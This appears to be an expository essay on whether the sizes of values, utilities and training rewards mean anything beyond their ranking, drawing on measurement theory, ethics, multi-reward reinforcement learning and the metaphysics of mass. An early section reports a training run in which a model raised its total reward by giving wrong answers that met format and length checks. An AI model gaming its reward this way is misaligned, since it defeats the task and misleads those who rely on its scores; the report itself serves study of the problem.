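# Whether the size of values and rewards means anything beyond their order

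## What a number on a value scale can mean

Philosophers, economists and engineers use numbers to represent how good an outcome is, how strongly a moral theory supports an act, or how well a computer program has answered a question. When a decision combines two sets of these numbers, the result depends on how much a difference in one set counts against a difference in the other. Ethicists and measurement theorists have long disagreed about whether there are facts about the sizes of these differences or only about how the options rank. A practical version of this question arises in training AI systems.

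Suppose two reward signals each score two options. Option A gets 3 on the first signal and 1 on the second, and option B gets 1 and 2. A wins on the total, 4 to 3. If every score on the second signal is multiplied by 3, A has 3 and 3, B has 1 and 6, and B wins 7 to 6. Yet the first signal still ranks A above B, and the second still ranks B above A. The multiplication also preserves the ratios of differences within the second signal. If a third option, C, originally gets 4 on that signal, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, both before the multiplication and after it, when the three scores are 3, 6 and 12.

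Multiplying the second signal by *k* gives A a total of 3 + *k* and B a total of 1 + 2*k*, so B wins whenever *k* is greater than 2. A leads by two points on the first signal and B leads by one point on the second, so B wins only if its one point is worth more than A's two. The result therefore depends on the second signal's unit. Adding a constant to that signal would make no difference, since both options would gain the same amount.

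### Rewards and choice-worthiness

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training procedure gives to something a system has done, and training adjusts the system so that it earns more. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The system had drifted towards wrong answers that earned two points out of three by meeting the format and length requirements. Some rewards come from fixed checks like these, and others come from a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs. Engineers usually fit this function to people's comparisons between outputs.

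The same problem arises in ethics when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. A moral theory is a general account of what people ought to do, such as utilitarianism. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so this person might have a credence of 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another. Choice-worthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. The arithmetic for two theories is the same as for the two signals. It applies most directly to people who favour choosing the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness, which is the average of an option's scores under each theory, weighted by credence.

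### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on the question in 1932, and after seven years of debate its members still disagreed about as much as they had at the start. One member held that a law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to devise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that measurement takes several forms, which differ in which changes to the numbers preserve the information in the scale.

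| Scale | Permitted change | What all versions agree on | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which item ranks higher | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Positive affine transformation: *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Ratios of differences | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplication: *x* becomes *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Ratios of levels | Mass, length, kelvin |

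Stevens put a fourth kind below these, the nominal scale, whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. Absolute scales are at the other end, and their numbers can't be changed at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives counting and probability as the examples. If credences are probabilities, they therefore have no adjustable unit, and any freedom to change the numbers in a credence-weighted sum of moral scores has to come from the scores.

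Temperature illustrates the difference between an interval scale and a ratio scale. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer double the second. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the hotter object is only about a tenth above the cooler one. Differences can be compared on either kind of scale. If Rome is 10 Celsius degrees warmer than Oslo today and was 5 degrees warmer a month ago, the gap has doubled in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, where it went from 9 degrees to 18. The Mohs scale, which runs from 1 for the softest mineral to 10 for the hardest, is only ordinal, so equal steps along it do not stand for equal increases in hardness.

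Mass earns its place on a ratio scale through facts about objects. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, set out the reasoning with a pan balance. The balance gives an ordering, according to which pan sinks, and putting two objects in one pan gives a way of combining them. A numerical scale *f* for mass then has to satisfy two conditions:

- *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* is at least as heavy as *b*;
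- *f*(*a* combined with *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Such a scale exists if the objects meet certain conditions. For example, the order in which they are combined must not matter, and adding the same weight to both pans must not change which side is heavier. No object can be infinitely heavier than another, so enough copies of a small weight will always match a large one. Once someone assigns one object a mass of 1, equal steps from it fix the rest of the scale, like the marks on a ruler. The unit is the only free choice, so any two such scales differ only by a constant factor.

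No instrument measures values the way a pan balance measures mass. Anyone who claims that values have an interval scale, on which the sizes of differences can be compared, therefore needs other facts to support the claim. Preferences over lotteries are the usual candidate.

### Meaningful statements

In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) compared two sentences about the sun. One was that its mass is greater than a certain number, with no unit given, so neither observation nor argument could establish whether it is true. The other was that the sun's mass is at least ten times the earth's, which is true in grams, pounds or any other unit. Suppes generalised from such cases that a statement that uses numbers is meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every transformation the scale permits. A false statement can therefore be meaningful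 too. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) gives the example of the claim that a mouse weighs more than an elephant, which is false in every unit.

The test rules out some calculations that look harmless. In another of Suppes's cases, a psychologist has scores that only rank people and divides each score by the person's age. A 7-year-old who scores 3 has a quotient of about 0.43, and a 12-year-old who scores 7 has a higher one, about 0.58. Relabeling the score of 3 as 6 keeps the ranking of scores the same but raises the younger subject's quotient to about 0.86, which reverses the comparison. Any hypothesis that ties intelligence to this quotient therefore depends on labels that the psychologist was free to change.

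*Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) applies the same idea to rules for combining scores: a ranking method is meaningful if rescaling the inputs leaves the resulting ranking alone. Let *u* and *v* be two interval scales, and let each have its own unit and zero, so that *u* may become *au* + *b* and *v* may become *cv* + *d*. A's total minus B's total is then

*a*(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) + *c*(*v*(A) − *v*(B)).

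The constants *b* and *d* cancel. If A is ahead on both scales, the result is positive whatever *a* and *c* are. If the scales disagree, the sign depends on the ratio of *a* to *c*. In the opening example the expression is 2*a* − *c*, which can be made positive or negative by the choice of *a* and *c*. Ranking by the sum is meaningful only where something requires *a* and *c* to be equal, that is, where the two scales share a unit.

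Multiplying the scores avoids this problem. A's product is 3 and B's is 2, and when the second signal triples they become 9 and 6, so A still wins. But multiplying requires a true zero on each scale. If we add 10 to both scores on the first signal, B wins by 22 to 13.

Stevens tolerated averaging ordinal data, although it broke his rules. He conceded that it often gives researchers fruitful results and saw little good in forbidding it, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. That tolerance does not extend to the two-signal case, where the choice of unit alone determines the outcome.

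### Four questions about size

Disputes about whether values have sizes tend to run four questions together:

1. Which of two items ranks higher?
2. How does one difference on a scale compare with another difference on the same scale?
3. How does a difference on one scale compare with a difference on another?
4. Could everything have been larger by the same factor?

Ranking two alternatives does not establish how far apart they are. As Chang points out in *Introduction*, one can be morally better than the other without being better by 2.34 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) recommends calling things "incommensurable" when they lack a common cardinal scale and "incomparable" when they cannot be ranked against each other. Even a ranking may be missing. In Joseph Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist,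 and neither career seems better. They do not seem equal either, because a slightly improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, and it does not appear to be. Some philosophers conclude that the careers are incomparable, and others that "better" is vague here. Chang concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

Even if we can compare amounts within each of two scales, we may not be able to compare amounts across them. Physicists can say that one particle has twice the mass of another, or three times the charge, but whether a particle has more mass than charge depends on the units used.

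Engineers who train a system on several rewards need to combine them into one number. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) explains that a common method called GRPO adds the raw rewards before rescaling the total, so the units of each reward affect the result. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward that lies between 0 and 1 with one whose size depends on the system's vocabulary. Adding them before rescaling lowered accuracy, and the second reward had roughly ten times as much influence as the first on the adjustments to the system. The paper fixed this by normalising each reward separately, subtracting its average over a group of answers to the same prompt and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this amounts to weighting each raw reward by the inverse of its standard deviation, which sets an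 exchange rate between the rewards and gives more weight to those that vary little.

That exchange rate produces a tie when applied to A and B alone. It rescales A's two-point lead on the first signal and B's one-point lead on the second to the same size, even if somebody has already tripled the second signal. The tie therefore passes the test of meaningfulness, but only because the rule stipulates that equal spreads count equally. Nobody has discovered that one point on the second signal matters as much as two on the first. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, distinguish meaningfulness from usefulness for the decision at hand, and this tie could be meaningful without being useful.

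Other engineers choose not to equalise the components. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides them all by a single number, because treating each one separately would erase their relative scale. This makes sense only if the original proportions were worth keeping. Another option is to add percentile ranks instead of the values themselves. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) notes that this avoids the mismatch of scales but discards information about magnitude.

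Unlike changing an exchange rate, enlarging every signal by the same factor cannot reverse a ranking by sums. In the opening example, A wins by 4 to 3, and if both signals are tripled, it still wins, by 12 to 9. The exchange rate could therefore be definite even if it were unclear whether saying that everything is three times larger describes anything.

Doubling every number on a list of masses may record a switch from kilograms to half-kilograms while the objects stayed the same. Or the unit may have stayed the same while every object became twice as massive, if that is possible. Both change the numbers in the same way, so we cannot tell them apart from the arithmetic alone. A magnitude is the amount of a quantity that a thing has, as distinct from the number that represents it in some unit. The question is whether magnitudes could all have been different while every relation between them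 stayed the same.

Absolutists hold that relations such as "twice as much" obtain because of more fundamental amounts that things have. Comparativists hold that the relations themselves are fundamental and that there are no further facts about absolute amounts. In *Quantitative Properties*, Eddon describes a simple view of this kind, on which one object is twice as massive as another and there is nothing more to say about how much mass either has independently of its relations to other things. Chang uses "comparativism" for a different view, that a justified choice always requires comparing the alternatives.

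Comparativism allows for more than order. A comparativist about mass, for example, accepts that one object can be twice or three times as massive as another, and so keeps a ratio scale and everything it can express. The comparativist denies only the supposed further fact that would distinguish the actual world from one with all the masses doubled.

Whether comparativism allows a correct exchange rate between scales depends on which relations it counts as basic. If those relations hold only within a single signal or moral theory, the multiplier *k* has no correct value, and whoever adds the scores has chosen one. But a comparativist might also count as basic the relation that A's lead according to one theory is twice B's lead according to another. Then *k* has a correct value, and the comparativist can add scores as freely as an absolutist can, while still denying that both leads could have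 doubled together. Absolutism doesn't guarantee an exchange rate either. Someone who believes that a stone has absolute amounts of mass and charge still can't say which is larger. To compare scores across moral theories, an absolutist about value must also claim that the theories assign amounts of the same quantity.

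## What fixes the size of a difference within one scale

If one gap in value is twice or four times another, something beyond the ranking must make it so. The candidates are preferences between lotteries, direct comparisons of gaps, and ways of combining goods that resemble laying lengths end to end.

### Preferences between lotteries

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get sizes out of choices under risk. A lottery, in their sense, is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms that a person's preferences must satisfy:

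- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view is not allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the coins are weighted.
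- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C. We give C the number 0 and A the number 1. By continuity, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Suppose it gives an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. The scale must give each lottery the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers, so this lottery gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and B gets the same number because it is equally good. The gap between C and B is therefore four times the gap between B and A. The same method works for outcomes outside the range from C to A. If D is better than A, and A is as good as an even chance of D or C, then D gets 2.

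We chose the 0 and the 1 freely, but nothing after that was up to us. Someone who gives C 10 and A 60 has to give B 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, and the gaps of 40 and 10 still stand at four to one. The general proof, which Bowling and colleagues include, follows the same lines. Any outcome *x* is as good as some chance *c* of the best outcome and 1 − *c* of the worst, so every scale *u* that fits the preferences must satisfy

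*u*(*x*) = *u*(worst) + *c*(*u*(best) − *u*(worst)).

The value of *c* comes from the person's preferences, and probabilities have no adjustable unit, so *c* is the same on every such scale. Two scales can differ only in the numbers they give to the best and worst outcomes. They are therefore positive affine transformations of each other, which makes the scale an interval scale.

Moving the zero of an interval scale doesn't change how expected value ranks complete lotteries. The probabilities in each lottery sum to 1, so adding 32 to every outcome adds 32 to every lottery's expected value. Rast (2024), in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*, argues that averaging by probability generally calls for a ratio scale. His example has two equally good outcomes with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7. If both score 0, their expected values tie at 0, but if we move the zero so that both score 32,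 they become 3.2 and 22.4. But the example leaves out the outcomes that account for the remaining probability.

Lotteries can also compare gaps that have no outcome in common. Suppose W is better than X, and Y is better than Z. The two gaps are equal exactly when an even chance of W or Z is as good as an even chance of X or Y. This comparison requires only a judgement of indifference between the two lotteries, with no numbers assigned to the outcomes.

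The method doesn't work when people can't rank the options. If the careers of the lawyer and the clarinettist are incomparable, completeness fails and there is no break-even probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that two things that stand in no positive value relation cannot go on one cardinal scale.

### Rewards from lotteries

Bowling and colleagues used this construction to examine the reward hypothesis, a claim about machine learning that the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed. The hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences may belong to the system or to its designer.

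The four axioms are enough to define a reward for each step as the change in utility that the step brings about. But computing that change may require remembering everything that happened earlier. Engineers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and this requires a fifth axiom.

Under the new axiom, putting the same step *t* before two different histories can only multiply the gap in value between them by some factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. The paper can state this as an axiom on preferences because lotteries already express ratios of gaps. When γ(*t*) is 1, for example, the person doesn't care which of the two histories gets delayed, so an even chance of "*t* and then the first history" or "the second history" must be as good as an even chance of "*t* and then the second history" or "the first history".

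Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility *u*, a reward *r* and a discount factor γ such that expected utility ranks the lotteries and

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

The empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, has a utility of 0 because a sum with no terms is 0. That leaves only the unit of reward to choose. A step earns a positive reward if taking it and then stopping is better than the empty history, and a negative one if it is worse.

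The algorithm in the paper's appendix finds these numbers by first sorting the empty history, every single step and every step taken twice in a row from worst to best. For each one, it considers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and adjusts the chance of the best until the preferences are nearly indifferent between the gamble and the item. Suppose this break-even chance is 0.3 for the empty history and 0.5 for a certain step. The reward for that step is the difference, 0.2. If the break-even chance for taking the step twice is 0.6, its utility is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and since 0.3 = 0.2 + γ × 0.2, the discount factor γ is 0.5. The size of every reward therefore comes from a judgement about which risks are worth taking.

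Some ordinary goals break the axioms, so no single reward can capture them, whatever sizes the designer chooses. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its average energy use at or below 10 units. Plan A takes 30 minutes and uses 10 units, while plan B takes 20 minutes and uses 14, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Suppose each plan is then mixed equally with plan C, which takes 60 minutes and uses 2 units. The mixture with A averages 45 minutes and 6 units, and the mixture with B averages 40 minutes and 8 units. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is now better because it is faster. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract case with the same structure, and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

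Goals that penalise variation cause a different problem. Suppose a system receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot produce this policy. This case violates the fifth axiom, and the designer can fix it by making the reward depend on the earlier result too.

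### Attitudes to risk and amounts of good

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used lotteries to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the better outcome is the one with more total well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains one of his two theorems. If moral evaluation depends only on people's own evaluations, and both kinds of evaluation satisfy the axioms, then one prospect is better than another exactly when the sum of the utility numbers that individuals give it is higher.

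The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of these numbers may not be a sum of well-being. In one of Rast's examples, someone prefers $800 for certain to an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. We can represent this preference by setting utility equal to the square root of the money, which gives the certain sum a utility of 28.3 and the gamble an expected utility of 22.4. On this scale, the first $800 adds 28.3 and the next $1,200 adds only about 16.4. The same choice fits two explanations: the later dollars may do the person less good, or every dollar may do the same amount of good and the person may simply dislike risk. In the second case, the next $1,200 adds one and a half times as much good as the first $800, even though it adds less utility.

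Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection back to the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal. Preferences between lotteries are only a ranking of lotteries. If we square the number of every lottery in the example with A, B and C, the ranking stays the same, but the three outcomes now get 1, 0.64 and 0, and the ratio of the gaps is no longer four to one. The squared numbers do not give each lottery the average of its outcomes' numbers, but Harsanyi's critics can ask why a scale of well-being should do so.

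According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen thought that neither of Harsanyi's theorems concerned utilitarianism proper, and he kept only some of the mathematics. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this view without examining it further, while those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992), the philosopher John Broome accepts that the axioms alone don't make utility a measure of good. He adds Bernoulli's hypothesis, named after Daniel Bernoulli, that the best prospect is the one with the highest expected good. If this is true, expected good and expected utility rank all prospects in the same way. By the uniqueness result, good must then be a positive affine transformation of utility, so a gap four times as large in utility is also four times as large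 in good.

The hypothesis allows people to be cautious with money, since each extra dollar may do less good than the last, but it rules out caution about good itself. An even chance of 0 or 100 units of good has to be better than 49 units for certain, so anyone who would rather a friend had the certain 49 has a reason to reject the hypothesis. Broome defends it by connecting the different contexts in which we weigh goods. In Harsanyi's theorem, the utilities used to evaluate risks are also added across people, and Broome extends the reasoning to different times in a life. A number used in all these contexts is more plausibly an amount of good than one that only predicts which gambles someone will accept.

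Greaves (2016) gives another answer to the objection in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. Greaves argues that the word "well-being" was indeterminate between several quantities, whereas Sen and Weymark assume that it already names a definite one, which utility may or may not match. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi did as much for utilitarianism, on this point, as anyone could coherently ask. This is persuasive if we have no other way of telling how large a difference in well-being is. If we do have one, the person who dislikes risk could exist, and the objection stands.

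This objection matters less to an engineer who sets rewards by Bowling and colleagues' method. A system that maximises expected reward will take the risks its designer wants it to take, whether or not the numbers measure anything else. The objection applies again if someone later reads one reward as twice the benefit of another.

### Comparing gaps directly

People seem to compare gaps between values without thinking about lotteries. Going from severe pain to comfort looks like a bigger improvement than going from comfort to luxury. Difference measurement starts from such judgements, which order pairs of items rather than single items. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) works with the values themselves rather than the numbers that represent them, and sets out conditions under which this ordering yields sizes. If the gap from *a* to *b* is at least as large as the gap from *d* to *e*,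 and the gap from *b* to *c* is at least as large as the gap from *e* to *f*, then the gap from *a* to *c* must be at least as large as the gap from *d* to *f*. We must also be able to divide any gap in half, and to copy any gap so that it starts from any other value.

With these conditions in place, we can measure one gap by another. If four copies of the gap between A and B, laid end to end, exactly fill the gap between B and C, the second gap is four times the first. If the copies don't fit exactly, we can look for a number of copies of each gap that add up to the same length, or approximate the ratio more and more closely. We can then build a scale on which the differences between numbers represent the gaps, and we are again free to choose its zero and unit.

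This scale need not agree with the one from lotteries. Suppose someone judges that B is exactly halfway between C and A, but won't exchange B for a gamble between A and C unless the chance of A is at least 80%. Direct comparison puts B at 0.5, and the lottery puts it at 0.8. A defender of Bernoulli's hypothesis has to say that one judgement is mistaken, while Sen and Weymark can accept both and attribute the difference to caution.

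That dispute depends on what the direct judgements are about. Nebel suggests interpreting the gap between two lives as the strength of a rational agent's preference for one over the other. If a person can recognise strength of preference apart from choices under risk, it provides an independent check on utility. But a critic could reply that we only know what "twice as strong" means by asking what risks the person would accept, in which case the scale of preference strength repeats the utility scale.

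Even when the facts about gaps are settled, we can choose whether to represent them by subtraction or by division. If we label three values 0, 1 and 2 and compare gaps by subtraction, the two gaps are equal, because each label is one more than the last. We could also label the same values 1, 10 and 100 and compare gaps by division. The gaps are still equal, because each label is ten times the last. Nebel, following earlier measurement theorists, points out that the two systems represent the same intervals. Someone who subtracted the second set of labels would get 9 and 90 and wrongly conclude that one gap was ten times the other.

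The sizes of gaps aren't arbitrary despite this freedom, because the number of copies of one gap that fit into another is the same under both systems. If we add a fourth value, labeled 3 on the first system and 1,000 on the second, the gap from the second value to the fourth is two copies of the gap from the first to the second on both systems. In the division system, we compare gaps using logarithms, and we can multiply the labels by a positive constant or raise them to a positive power without changing these comparisons. So positive affine transformations define an interval scale only once we've agreed to represent gaps by subtraction.

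### Joining goods together

Besides comparing gaps between lengths or masses, we can join two objects and compare the result with a third, as with masses on the pan balance. Measurement theorists call this extensive measurement, and it gives a ratio scale. It would also settle the size of gaps, since if *a* joined with *b* equals *c*, then *c* exceeds *a* by exactly *b*.

Addition is a convention here too. If rods of length 2 and 3 join to make one of length 5, we could instead label the three rods 100, 1,000 and 100,000, and represent joining by multiplication. Weymark used this freedom to argue that Harsanyi was not entitled to assume a representation by sums. Nebel draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Ethics without numbers*, that utilitarians don't need to insist on sums because their view is about combining well-being, not about operations on the labels.

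But they do need some way of combining well-being. Nebel (2023) explains in *The Sum of Well-Being* why an interval scale can't supply one. If we add the temperatures of two systems at 2 °C, the resulting 4 represents only the sum of their differences from the freezing point of water, not a total temperature of 4 °C. Declaring some life to be the zero of well-being would not be enough, because we would also need to show that such a life contains no well-being. A natural way of combining goods would show this, since the zero would be whatever makes no difference when we add it.

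Nebel considers several ways of joining goods and finds controversial assumptions in each. One is to join segments within a life, such as its first five minutes and the next ten. The value of the whole must then depend only on how good each segment is, not on their order. But many people think that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain equally good segments. A segment spent working towards becoming an astronaut also seems to be worth more if the person becomes one in the next segment. A further condition, that no good is infinitely greater than another, implies that enough barely worthwhile moments would add up to something better than any wonderful life.

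We could also put whole lives side by side in a population. If we then compare populations by how good they are overall, the axioms require that the best population is always the one with the largest sum of well-being. Egalitarians reject this, though many say they care about total well-being as well as equality. If we instead compare populations by how much well-being they contain, we assume what we wanted to explain. Nebel compares this to asking whether enough feathers contain more density than an anvil. Comparing populations by how good they are for their members doesn't work either. A group in which every life is excellent seems better off than a larger group of mediocre lives, but enough mediocre lives would always have the larger sum.

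We could also imagine one person living the lives one after another, without any memory of the earlier ones. On some theories of personal identity, this is impossible. This approach also implies that anyone with a good life should want to repeat it as many times as possible, but a person can reasonably think their life is good without wanting that.

Nebel leaves open whether well-being has a sum, since someone might accept one of these assumptions. His doubts also don't affect comparisons of differences in well-being. If the same people exist whichever option we choose, we can compare two options by adding up everyone's gains and losses, provided that we can compare the gains and losses of different people. This doesn't require a zero or a way of joining lives. We do need a zero when the options contain different numbers of people.

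### Whether "better than" has a single scale

Rast argues that we shouldn't expect one answer for every use of "better than". Linguists have looked for an answer in ordinary speech, where people describe one plan as "much better" than another, which seems to require an interval scale, and sometimes call a solution "ten times better", which seems to require a ratio scale. Rast replies that ranks alone can give these phrases a meaning. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* run from best to worst, we can score them 4, 3, 2 and 1, so *a* is "twice as good" as *c*. In a ranking of seven items, "much better" could mean ahead by at least 30% of the length of the list. The first item would then be much better than the fifth, but the third would not be much better than the fifth.

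These definitions show that the phrases don't prove that sizes exist, but the definitions are poor substitutes for sizes. If we add a fifth item at the bottom of the first list, *a* scores 5 and *c* scores 3, so *a* is no longer twice as good as *c*, even though neither has changed.

Rast also rejects the argument that values must have sizes because decisions under risk would otherwise be intractable, since that would show only that sizes are convenient, not that they exist. He proposes that whether a difference has a size depends on the respect in which we compare things. Money has a ratio scale, and one runner can be 1.38 times faster than another. But nobody should accept that democracy is 1.38 times better than oligarchy, and "twice" or "ten times" would be no more credible taken literally. Paying a debt is better than not paying it, and Rast thinks there is often nothing to add about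 how much better.

Most decisions involve several such respects. Someone choosing bathroom tiles may care about their cost, how easy they are to replace and how they look. Cost has a ratio scale, but Rast sees no evidence that looks have more than a ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method could still produce numbers for looks if the buyer would say what chance of the most attractive tile is as good as having the second for certain. Rast accepts that such questions can force judgements onto a scale, but doubts they show that the sizes existed beforehand. His doubt is strongest when the buyer has no settled answer until someone asks. If she would give the same answer however the question was put, it is harder to argue that her preferences contain only a ranking.

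Rast acknowledges a drawback of his view. A ranking of looks can't be combined with a cost in euros without losing information, and measurement theory doesn't justify turning the ranks into amounts. The buyer may still pay €200 more for the blue tiles than for the grey ones, but on Rast's view that payment need not reflect any amount by which the blue tiles look better.

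## Absolutism and comparativism about physical quantities

Rast doubts that there is any amount by which one tile looks better than another, but hardly anyone doubts that masses differ by some amount. Absolutists and comparativists agree that one stone can be three times as massive as another, and disagree only about why. Philosophers have developed this debate most fully for mass, and later applied its arguments to value.

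### Two accounts of a mass ratio

Shamik Dasgupta set the terms of the current debate in 2013 with definitions that Martens (2021) quotes in *The (un)detectability of absolute Newtonian masses*. Absolutists hold that the most fundamental facts about the masses of bodies include facts about which intrinsic mass each body has. Comparativists hold that the most fundamental facts concern only how bodies are related in mass, and that all other facts about mass hold in virtue of those relations. Martens prefers weaker definitions, on which the two sides disagree only about whether mass ratios hold because of absolute masses. For example, someone who thinks that particles get their masses by interacting with the Higgs field can deny that masses are fundamental and still be an absolutist in this weaker sense.

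Absolutists don't have to treat the kilogram as special, since "6 kg" and "6,000 g" are two names for one magnitude. Sider's *Comparativism versus Absolutism 1* describes Brent Mundy's version of absolutism, which doesn't use units. It starts with masses and two relations between them. One mass can be at least as large as another, and two masses can add up to a third. Each stone has one of these masses, and the relations between the masses determine how the stones compare in mass.

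Comparativists have to explain what makes it true that a laptop has a mass of 2 kg. *Holism and Metaphysical Grounds* (2010), a response to a talk by Dasgupta, explains why it isn't enough that the laptop is twice as massive as the standard kilogram, the metal cylinder near Paris that defined the unit until 2019. Relative to nearly everything else, the cylinder might have been twice as massive as it actually is, and a laptop twice as massive as that cylinder would then have been 4 kg. The laptop's mass in kilograms therefore has to depend on the whole network of mass relations.

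Absolutism seems closer to common sense. Schwarz, in *The metaphysics of quantities*, remarks that one object seems to be more massive than another because of what the two objects are like. But if masses such as 2 kg and 3 kg are simple, separate properties, he finds it puzzling that nothing can have both and that they come in a numerical order.

Jacobs (2024), in *Comparativist Theories or Conspiracy Theories?*, argues for absolutism from how mass ratios combine. If A is twice as massive as B, and B is three times as massive as C, then A is six times as massive as C. Underlying amounts of mass explain this easily, because B's mass cancels when we multiply A/B by B/C. If there are no such amounts, the basic mass relations still behave as though there were, which Jacobs compares to a conspiracy. But Mundy's absolutist also has to accept, without explanation, basic facts about which masses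 add up to which.

### Why absolute mass might be dispensable

Dasgupta's argument for comparativism has three premises:

1. If every mass were doubled, nobody could detect the difference.
2. We should avoid believing in undetectable structure where we can do without it.
3. We can do without absolute masses, because mass relations are enough for physics.

He concludes that we should not believe that absolute masses are more fundamental than the relations. The first premise is plausible given how a pan balance works. A stone that balances two copies of the standard kilogram would still balance them if all three objects were twice as massive.

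The history of physics supports the second premise. Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, so he thought that every body had an absolute velocity as well as a velocity relative to other bodies. Suppose that everything in the universe were moving 100 km/h faster in the same direction. All relative motions would be the same, and Newton's laws imply that every experiment would have the same result. Gottfried Leibniz objected that God would have had no reason to choose one of these universes over the other. Most philosophers now prefer a theory called neo-Newtonian spacetime, in which there is absolute acceleration but no absolute velocity. Dasgupta thinks we should likewise reject absolute mass.

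Sider, in *Comparativism versus Absolutism 2*, worries about how far this reasoning extends, since Dasgupta has also used it to argue against fundamental individual objects. Sider also suggests that the fault in Newton's theory may be redundancy rather than undetectability. Newton's space contains an extra relation, being in the same place at different times, and the laws of motion work without it. If so, Sider thinks the argument doesn't carry over to mass, because comparativists replace the relations between masses in Mundy's theory with relations between objects, rather than simply deleting something. This replacement is an improvement only if the laws work as well afterwards.

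Newton's second law shows what the replacement involves. When equal forces act on two bodies *x* and *y*, their masses *m* and accelerations *a* satisfy

*m*(*x*)/*m*(*y*) = *a*(*y*)/*a*(*x*).

A body three times as massive therefore accelerates a third as much, and doubling every mass makes no difference to the equation. But these ratios are still numbers, and a comparativist who wants a law about objects alone has to compare multiples instead, such as any object three times as massive as *x* with any object twice as massive as *y*. Sider points out that these objects may not exist, and the law could then be false even though *x* and *y* move as Newton predicted. The law would also make the behaviour of two bodies depend on objects arbitrarily far away. Mundy's absolutist can avoid relying on other objects by comparing masses that exist whether or not anything has them.

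### The escape-velocity objection

David Baker attacked the first premise with examples from Newtonian physics, which he presents in *Some Consequences of Physics for the Comparative Metaphysics of Quantity* (2014). His best-known example concerns escape velocity, the speed that a projectile needs to leave a planet for good. For a planet of mass *M* and radius *r*, this speed is

*v* = √(2*GM*/*r*),

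where *G* is the gravitational constant. The projectile's own mass does not matter. The escape velocity of the Earth is about 11.2 km/s, so a projectile launched straight up at 12 km/s never comes back, if we ignore the air.

If all masses are doubled while *G*, all positions and all initial velocities stay the same, the escape velocity rises by a factor of √2, to about 15.8 km/s. The projectile that leaves at 12 km/s now climbs to a height of roughly 8,600 km and falls back. A pan balance would not reveal the doubling, but watching the projectile would. Martens builds on this to argue that absolute masses are detectable in at least a weak sense.

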